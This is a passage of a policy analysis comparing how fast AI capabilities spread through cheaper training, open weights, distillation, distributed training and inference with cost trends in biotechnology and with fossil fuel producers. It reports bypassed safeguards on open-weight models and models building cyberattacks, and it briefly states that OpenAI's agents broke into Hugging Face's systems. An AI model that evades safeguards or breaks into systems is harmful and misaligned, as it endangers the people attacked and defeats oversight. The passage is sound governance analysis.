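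The largest training runs were projected to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only a few companies and governments could afford. The trend from GPT-4 pointed to about $310 million by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, cost $490 million. By July 2026, however, known costs had fallen below the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive run known by then cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, while the trend pointed to about eighteen times. Developers may have slowed the growth of their spending, or they may have disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the cost of their newest runs.

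Final training runs are a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute on research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs of models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, presumably including the cost of serving customers, compared with $433 million in 2023. A rival that learns from the leader which methods work can avoid much of the research spending.

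Training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than training costs have grown. Part of the gap is explained by computing getting about 1.3x cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Cost is a serious barrier only for the largest training runs. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, and one at the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement would cost about $1 million. Thousands of companies could pay either amount.

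### What it costs to match an older model

Researchers track the compute needed for a fixed capability by picking a level of performance and finding the smallest amount of compute that reaches it in each later year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, a reduction of about 1.7x a year.

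Estimates for language models are higher and vary more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months across models from 2012 to 2023. It therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which most writers round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason.

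Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests, which reflect some of the gains from post-training. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The paper puts k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the compute needed falls about 6x a year.

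The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fall of about 4x a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20x. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they give a range of 1x to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. Scher, who led the work on MIRI's draft agreement, sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests, then tracked the smallest training run that had reached each score. The median result was that the size of that run fell 16x a year. An average weighted by his own judgement was about 60x.

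Results for single score levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year because a few unusual models can determine the whole trend. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post suspected that Scher's figures came mainly from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which had used compute wastefully and so made their successors look efficient. Scher removed both models and got 44x instead of 60x, with the median unchanged, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher predicted 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and the commenter predicted about 13x.

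The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the cost of matching an existing capability falls. A company that is catching up knows its goal is possible and can often train on the outputs of the model it wants to match. The two papers by Ho and colleagues are closer to measuring how fast methods improve for everybody, and the 2025 paper excludes models known to have learned from a larger one. Catch-up is the better measure of how quickly a dangerous capability could spread, although Scher's data on it are noisy.

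Developers who catch up save compute partly by building on models that others paid to train. DistilBERT, an early example of a model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates, and suspects that better data explains much of the progress that researchers usually credit to algorithms. Ho's best guess for total progress is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

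Costs may also fall more slowly for people with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. By extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP, they estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times, though their largest experiments used only about 10^18. If the pattern is real, large companies gain more from the same methods than small groups do.

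### A $500 million run after three years

Suppose a company trains the best model of the day for $500 million. The table shows the cost of training the best model three years later if the 2.4x trend continued, and the cost of matching the original model by then at each estimated rate.

| What the money buys after three years | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The best model of that day | $500 million × 2.4³ | $6.9 billion |
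| The original capability, at 3x a year | $500 million ÷ 3³ | $18.5 million |
| The original capability, at 6x a year | $500 million ÷ 6³ | $2.3 million |
| The original capability, at 16x a year | $500 million ÷ 16³ | $122,000 |
| The original capability, at 60x a year | $500 million ÷ 60³ | $2,300 |

The calculation treats savings in compute as savings in cost, so it assumes that the price of an operation stays the same and that spending on staff, data and failed experiments shrinks along with the run. Cheaper chips would lower the figures further. If the number of operations a dollar buys grew 1.3 times each year, $18.5 million would fall to about $8.4 million. Staff costs would raise the figures, because even a small team needs people who know how to train a model. Having to buy hardware instead of renting it would also raise them, which matters for someone avoiding a cloud provider's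 checks. A buyer willing to wait could use fewer chips and run them for longer.

The last row is hard to believe, and nobody has observed a rate of 60x lasting three years at one level of capability. GPT-4 gives a more realistic estimate. In Scher's data, the compute needed to reach a score of 20, which GPT-4 passed in March 2023, fell by about 8.6x a year until July 2025. That is a fall of about 150x over 28 months, which would reduce GPT-4's $40 million to roughly $270,000. The true fall is probably smaller, because the tests include skills that nobody was trying to teach a model in early 2023.

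If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the high cost of the first dangerous model only delays the point at which many more actors can afford one. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 3x a year, a capability that first cost $500 million would take nearly eight years to fall to $100,000. It would take just under five years at 6x a year and about three at 16x.

These rates also affect how long chip controls could work. MIRI's draft agreement assumes a rate of 3x a year. At the 20x that Scher later forecast, the agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop below one within a year. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Stopping frontier training would also help a little, because there would be no newer, better models to copy, but developers could still learn from existing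 ones.

### What it costs to read and write DNA

The best-known cost curve in biology is for sequencing, or reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has estimated the cost of sequencing one human genome since 2001. The figures below are rounded, and the last column gives the average yearly fall in cost since the row above.

| Date | Cost of one human genome | Average fall per year |
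|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7 million | 1.5x |
| January 2012 | $7,700 | 5x |
| October 2015 | $1,200 | 1.6x |
| May 2022 | $500 | 1.1x |

Most of the fall in the cost of sequencing a genome came in about four years, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Companies have since advertised genome sequencing for around $100, though such prices usually cover only the chemicals and other supplies.

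Synthesis, which makes DNA, matters more for the risk of engineered pathogens than sequencing, which only reads it. The price of synthesis has also fallen more slowly than that of sequencing. A gene made to order cost roughly $10 per base (one letter of the sequence) around 2000 and about ten cents by the late 2010s, falling by a factor of about 1.3 a year on average. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reported that the price per base was still falling, but list prices for ordinary genes have mostly stayed between seven and ten cents, so recent declines have been small.

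Even at the estimate of 3x a year, the price of a fixed AI capability is falling faster than the price of either sequencing or synthesis has fallen on average since the early 2000s. Only the price of sequencing between 2007 and 2012 fell at a comparable rate. On price trends alone, fixed capabilities are spreading faster in AI than in biotechnology, the opposite of the original argument.

How much a fall in price widens access depends on how high the price was to begin with. A gene of 1,500 bases costs about $150, which a student could pay, so halving that price would hardly change who can buy one. A fall from $500 million to $18.5 million in the cost of training a once-frontier AI model would let many more organisations train one. Further price falls would therefore do little to spread biotechnology's cheapest inputs, while each fall in AI training costs still adds new actors.

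### Cheap materials and scarce skill

Cheap DNA does not give people the skills to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, but no scientific instructions.

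Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

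The AI group did somewhat better on some tasks. For instance, 69% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial is better evidence of how much skill the work requires than of how much AI helps. Only nine of 153 novices completed the core tasks, even with free materials, a working laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, although growing cells, apparently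 a hands-on skill, proved easier than the organisers had expected.

The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials or complete one piece of work from start to finish. But skilled people matter too. Esvelt thinks roughly 30,000 people could already assemble a virus, and cheaper DNA removes one of the obstacles they still face.

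Training an AI model also takes scarce skill, but people without that skill can use the model if its weights are open. A biologist who makes a virus cannot pass on the skill in the same way.

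## How open weights, distributed training and inference spread capabilities

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the result of a training run without giving away any chips. This is the most direct way for a capability to spread beyond the companies that first had it. A rival can also train on a stronger model's answers, split a training run among many small clusters, or use more compute for each answer from a weaker model. Compute controls work better against some of these methods than others.

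### Why nobody can recall open weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. After a release, the developer also cannot see who uses the model or make users install a corrected version. Some of the writers work for Z.ai, which openly releases its best models, the GLM series, so they are conceding a drawback of their own company's practice.

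Safeguards are also much less effective when weights are open. Developers of closed models run separate software that monitors for dangerous requests, but people who run a model on their own machines can leave that software out. Developers can also train the model to refuse, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

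Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They published the work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

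### Running a model on a few chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips because the developer has to process trillions of words within a few months. Running one copy mainly takes enough fast memory to hold the weights. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold one. The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement would therefore not stop a small group from running a dangerous model whose weights were public.

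Users can also shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, which halves the memory needed, and still reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much compute and expertise to run and adapt that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This is reasonable for the newest models, since a dozen or more H100s are expensive to buy, though people can rent them. But the barrier does not last long. According to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

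### How far open models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open model scored higher in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

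This test is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average. The top score on the index rose by about 14 points in the year to June 2026, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at that rate.

Epoch AI thinks its method may still understate the lag, because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and some of the gap may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly.

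CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a test CAISI had not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test was also harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only the skills needed for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by themselves. In one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open models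 released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. For GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a longer lag than the four months that The Straits Times attributes to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On a broader index, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months, and the private tests suggest that the lag on unfamiliar work is at the upper end of that range or beyond.

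### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute because those answers already contain the results of a long search. Without a stronger model to learn from, a developer has to discover what good answers look like, often by having its own model attempt problems many times and rewarding the successes. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model, also takes little compute because most of the computation was already done to produce the weights the developer starts from.

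The s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford in early 2025, combined the two. The researchers fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model from a few months earlier, on some competition mathematics. MIRI's draft requires approval only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, 400 times as much.

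The s1 project started from a model that Alibaba had already trained with on the order of 10^24 FLOP, and its reported gains were in a narrow field, so it did not create a frontier model for the price of a short chip rental. But a limit on chips would not have prevented s1's 26 minutes of training. Once a capable starting model is public, control depends on who can query the stronger model used to teach it.

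Closed developers can hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking customers who appear to be collecting training data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened such defences in October 2026, and estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if they hold back Chinese developers as effectively as chip controls do. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their gains to distillation. If the stronger model is open, nobody can block its use for distillation.

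### Training over ordinary networks

When chips train a model together, each one processes different text, calculates how the weights should change and must share the result before the next step. Data centres have high-speed connections for this. For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of changes takes up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take more than five minutes, while calculating it may take seconds.

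Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before it shares a compressed update. The company Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It used up to 112 H100s on three continents. Sharing updates once every 100 steps, as 8-bit numbers, cut the traffic about 400-fold.

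Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so INTELLECT-1 needed about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 8,000 times as high. Other groups have since trained larger models with distributed training, but a run with ten times INTELLECT-1's compute would still use only about 1/800 as much as Grok 4's.

The gap matters less if danger begins at a fixed level of compute. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Twenty groups that each stayed within MIRI's 16-chip limit could together reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency. At a third of full speed, it would take sixty groups. They would have to find one another and cooperate without attracting attention, which is probably harder than buying the chips.

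Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so limiting memory limits the model's size. He also suggests that internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it.

Cloud companies may also be able to spot training in their data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The accuracy falls when a customer spreads a run over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

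### Buying capability at run time

If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten attempts and 90% for 45. A user who can tell which attempts succeeded can therefore get a better result from the same model by paying for more inference. Repeated attempts are useful for cyberattacks, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. They are much less useful for designing a pathogen, because checking each attempt takes a laboratory.

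Training thresholds miss capability gained by using more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately. A model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length might need only 10^24 FLOP, which would put it well below the EU's threshold. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

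Training a model less and using more compute for each answer saves compute overall only if the number of answers is small enough. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP and the model with less training needs 100 times as much. That model saves about 10^26 FLOP in training and uses about 2 × 10^17 more on each answer, so it uses less compute overall until it has given about 500 million answers. A company with millions of customers would soon pass that number, so it would do better to train the larger model. A criminal who wanted a thousand answers would need about three and a half hours on 16 H100s at full speed. Training thresholds are therefore a better guide to what large companies will build than to what a small group could do.

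Heavy inference can also make AI easier to control. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that if models need a great deal of compute to work at their best, open or stolen weights matter less, because few people could afford to use them fully. Barnett similarly notes that if dangerous amounts of inference require large clusters, governments may already be monitoring those clusters. Both arguments are weaker for tasks that need only a few hours on a small cluster.

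### Repairing the thresholds

Most writers in this debate would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add other rules. The main proposals fail in different ways.

| Repair | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the FLOP threshold regularly | Models that methods or chips of the day have made cheaper or more common | Legislators and regulators move slowly |
| Count all the compute behind a model, including the models it learned from | Fine-tuning and distillation | Developers may not know or disclose the total |
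| Limit memory as well as chips in unmonitored clusters | Some distributed training | Small models still fit |
| Test what models can do | Capability from any source, if testers use enough inference | Regulators must first know that the model exists |
| Make cloud companies identify large inference customers | Heavy use of rented chips | It misses privately owned chips and may expose users' private requests |
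| Build FLOP meters into chips | Training and inference on new chips | It does not reach chips already sold |

People who want to revise thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them because they have different aims, and no single threshold can serve both for long. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, so that the strictest duties apply only to the leading developers. Barnett would lower a ban's threshold as algorithms improve, to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

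*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them, although often not to the standard a regulator would need. Ansari considers none adequate against a state that runs its own models. The ratings are largely his own judgement, and a second person who rated seven of the twenty agreed with him on five.

Meters on chips would count operations in both training and inference. They could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates in Ansari's hardware paper. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, most of the decade or so that the EUV chokepoint will probably last.

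### When a lead at the frontier is reassuring

The record so far supports Heim and colleagues' expectation that the most capable models will stay with a few developers. No open model has led the field in these comparisons, and companies with more chips can also run more inference. Leicht thinks a government could make the lead permanent by using the best AI to monitor chips and slow everyone else down, which would be the concentration of power he warns against.

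The concentration of frontier AI development in a few companies is reassuring if only the most capable systems are dangerous. The main example is a system so much more capable than earlier ones that its developers lose control of it. Supervising the few companies that could build such a system would remove most of that risk for now, even if older models spread. Concentration is much less reassuring if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If in January a closed model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the lags measured so far suggest that an open model could do the same by about the summer. Supervising the leading companies would then affect only when that capability became widely available.

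Even then, a lead can serve as the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, released about four months later, built working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos.

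Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. To use their lead, defenders must therefore also shorten the time between writing a fix and users installing it.

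Open models can help defenders. The AI platform Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks so far does not cover open ones, so a model that ends the defenders' lead could appear without that review.

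Biological defences take longer still. The new American policy on DNA screening will need about eleven months to take full effect, longer than any of the lags measured in 2026. A lead of a few months therefore helps software companies that can find and fix their own flaws the most, and helps hospitals or public health agencies much less unless they start preparing before the dangerous model exists.

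## Fossil fuel producers and upstream climate policy

Nearly all the carbon dioxide from the world's more than a billion drivers and two billion households comes from coal, oil and gas, which far fewer companies extract. People who call climate change the hardest of the three problems usually picture the many small emitters rather than these producers. If having few actors were enough to make a risk easy to govern, governments could have limited climate change by regulating the producers.

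### Tracing carbon to the companies that sold it

*Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (Heede, 2013) uses production records going back to 1854 to attribute 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were states that ran the industry themselves, such as the Soviet Union.

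Heede started with each producer's yearly output of coal, oil and gas. He subtracted the part that customers do not burn, such as oil that becomes plastic, and multiplied the rest by the carbon dioxide that each unit of fuel releases. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes, so a company that sells a billion barrels a year accounts for about 400 million tonnes, or 1% of the world's fossil emissions. He then added the producer's own emissions, such as methane leaks and gas burned off at wells. He also counted cement makers.

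The think tank InfluenceMap now updates Heede's database, Carbon Majors. In its figures for 2023, the listed producers' share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement grows as the list gets longer.

| Producers counted, 2023 | Share of emissions |
|---|---|
| 5 largest | 18% |
| 10 largest | 28% |
| 20 largest | About 42% |
| 36 largest | Just over half |
| All 169 active producers | 80% |

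Thirty-two companies accounted for more than half of fossil fuel carbon emissions in 2024, down from 38 companies five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

Covering the rest takes a much longer list. To keep the number of names manageable, Heede originally included only producers whose fuel contained at least 8 million tonnes of carbon a year, less than 0.1% of today's world total. This cutoff left out thousands of smaller companies. *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List* (2024), from the German campaign group Urgewald, includes 1,769 companies to cover 95% of oil and gas production, although some of them run pipelines or power stations instead of wells.

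Fossil fuel production is therefore less concentrated than AI compute, where five companies own 71% of the total, but far more concentrated than driving.

### Producers that governments own

The five largest producers in 2024 were Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom. All five are state-controlled, and together they accounted for 18% of emissions. The five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, accounted for 5.5%.

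Sixteen of the top 20 producers were state-owned companies. InfluenceMap counts 17 as state-controlled, probably because it treats China's cement industry as a single national producer. Governments therefore control at least 17 of the 32 producers behind half of all emissions. State-owned companies of all sizes accounted for 54% of the world total, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

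The number of governments is smaller still, because one government can own many producers. Thirty-one Chinese companies accounted for 22.8% of emissions in 2024. Inside Climate News names nine governments that control large producers on the list, matching the number of AI developers within a year of the frontier in June 2026.

State ownership makes restraint harder in one respect. A government can regulate a private company against the company's wishes, but when it owns the company and spends the profits, it has to restrain itself. The Iraqi government, for example, gets roughly nine-tenths of its revenue from oil.

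In 2024, 38 of 70 state-owned producers raised their emissions, while 54 of 94 private ones cut theirs, according to *단 32개 기업이 전 세계 이산화탄소 절반 배출했다* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Eco-Business takes the private companies' cuts as evidence that pressure from investors and campaigners works. Pressure may explain part of the cuts, but a private company's emissions also fall when its oilfields run down or when it sells a mine, which the new owner may keep running.

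### Whose emissions are they?

Nearly 90% of the emissions in Carbon Majors come from customers burning the fuel. Oil executives stress this demand. Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in January 2026 that his product would be in demand for "many, many, many decades". If people want fuel and can buy it elsewhere, the argument goes, a company that sells it is not the cause of the emissions. InfluenceMap replies that the largest producers also lobby against policies that would reduce demand, and so are partly responsible for how much fuel people use.

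The same tonne of emissions can be counted for the oil company, the airline and the passenger, as long as nobody adds the three totals together. Which of them should pay is a separate question. New York and Vermont have passed laws that make large producers help pay for climate damage, and Carbon Majors is one proposed basis for dividing the cost.

A count of actors depends on their control over emissions rather than their blame for them. The relevant measure is how much emissions would fall if a producer stopped. This is usually less than the producer's share of emissions in the database, because other producers would sell more.

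### Collecting a tax from a few thousand companies

The small number of fossil fuel producers makes a carbon tax easier to collect. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, estimated that the United States could cover about 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by taxing fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and nearly 90% at modest extra cost. The government would collect the tax near the start of the supply chain, from businesses such as coal mines and oil refineries, so it would not have to measure emissions from individual cars.

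Collecting the tax upstream reduces the number of taxpayers but not the number of voters who bear the cost, because the companies would pass most of it on. At $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the tax would add about 12 cents to a litre of petrol, enough for drivers to notice. Canada collected its carbon charge on fuel mainly from distributors, but the public opposition came from people who paid it at the pump and on their heating bills, and the government stopped charging households in April 2025.

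### Limiting extraction, and what leaks

A carbon tax raises the price of fuel and lets producers sell whatever people still want to buy. Supply-side policy limits extraction directly, for instance by refusing new licences, capping output or ending subsidies for producers. In *Cutting with Both Arms of the Scissors* (2018), Green and Denniss argued that governments should use supply-side policy alongside measures to reduce demand. Officials can monitor a few mines more cheaply than millions of chimneys. Refusing a new mine also avoids a long-lived investment that its owners would later fight to protect. The public may also find a ban on new mines easier to understand and support than a carbon price.

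The main economic objection is leakage, which occurs when a cut in one place causes an increase somewhere else. Suppose the world burns 100 million barrels of oil a day at $80 a barrel, and a producer that pumps 10 million cuts its output to 5 million. Suppose also that for each dollar the price rises, other producers pump 0.2 million barrels more and consumers burn 0.3 million fewer. The price rises until the two responses together make up for the missing 5 million barrels, which takes an increase of $10:

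- other producers pump 0.2 × 10 = 2 million barrels more
- consumers burn 0.3 × 10 = 3 million barrels fewer

World consumption falls by 3 million barrels instead of 5 million, so leakage is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. If s is the response of other producers to a one-dollar rise and d is the response of consumers, the general formula is:

leakage = s ÷ (s + d)

The producer's revenue falls from $800 million a day to $450 million, while the other producers' combined revenue rises from $7.2 billion to about $8.3 billion. A country that cuts production alone therefore loses money and increases its competitors' revenue.

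Measures that reduce demand also leak. If a group of countries burned 5 million fewer barrels a day, the price would fall by $10, consumers elsewhere would burn 3 million more, and the world total would fall by only 2 million. But if the group cut both its production and its consumption by 5 million barrels, the price would stay at $80. Outsiders would have no reason to change their behavior, and the world would burn 5 million fewer barrels.

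This is a large part of the argument in *The Case for a Supply-Side Climate Treaty* (Asheim et al., 2019), which proposes a treaty to limit production. The treaty would complement the Paris Agreement, under which countries set targets for emissions inside their own borders. Producers might even gain from limiting production. If they together held output at 97 million barrels a day in the example, the price would be $90 and their combined revenue would rise from $8 billion a day to $8.7 billion. But each would be tempted to exceed its quota, since it would get the higher price for every extra barrel.

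In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad proposed a different way to prevent leakage. Countries that want to cut emissions would buy the rights to fossil fuel deposits abroad and leave the fuel in the ground. They would need only the deposits that are barely worth exploiting, which other producers would open if the price rose. These should be cheap because their owners expect little profit. In the example, the group would buy the deposits that others would open as the price rose from $80 to about $97. Its cut of 5 million barrels would then reduce world consumption by the full 5 million.

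Such purchases have practical problems. An owner might threaten to dig just to get a better offer, and a later government might take the deposit back. Buyers would also be tempted to wait for each other to pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries contributed $3.6 billion. It had received about $13 million when it gave up in 2013. Ecuador was asking for donations and kept ownership of the oil, so this was not a strict test of Harstad's plan, but buyers would have a similar incentive to free-ride. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop the drilling, but the government has been slow to close the wells.

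### What governments and campaigners have tried

A few countries have limited their own production. Denmark stopped offering new oil and gas licences in 2020 and plans to end production by 2050. New Zealand banned new offshore exploration in 2018 and lifted the ban in 2025.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative campaigns for a binding agreement under which states would stop expanding production and then phase it out together, partly modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 2025, about eighteen countries supported the proposal. Many were small islands with no oil of their own, but the group also included Colombia, which exports coal and oil. None of the largest producing states had joined, and there was no treaty.

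The United Nations climate talks have moved slowly on fossil fuel production. In 2023, at the COP28 summit in Dubai, governments agreed on the need to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. At COP30 in Brazil two years later, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for doing so. *'Wrong side of history'* (Gilliver, 2026) reports that major producing countries opposed it and that negotiators removed every mention of fossil fuels from the final deal. According to InfluenceMap, the opponents included the states that control 17 of the top 20 producers. The summits work by consensus, so a few states can block the rest.

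Colombia and the Netherlands responded by holding a conference outside the UN process, in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Delegates from 57 countries attended the high-level part, but only 27 sent ministers, deputy ministers or ambassadors, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The participants made up about a third of the world economy, according to the hosts' takeaways from the Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels (2026). The United States and China together make up more than that, so at least one of them did not take part.

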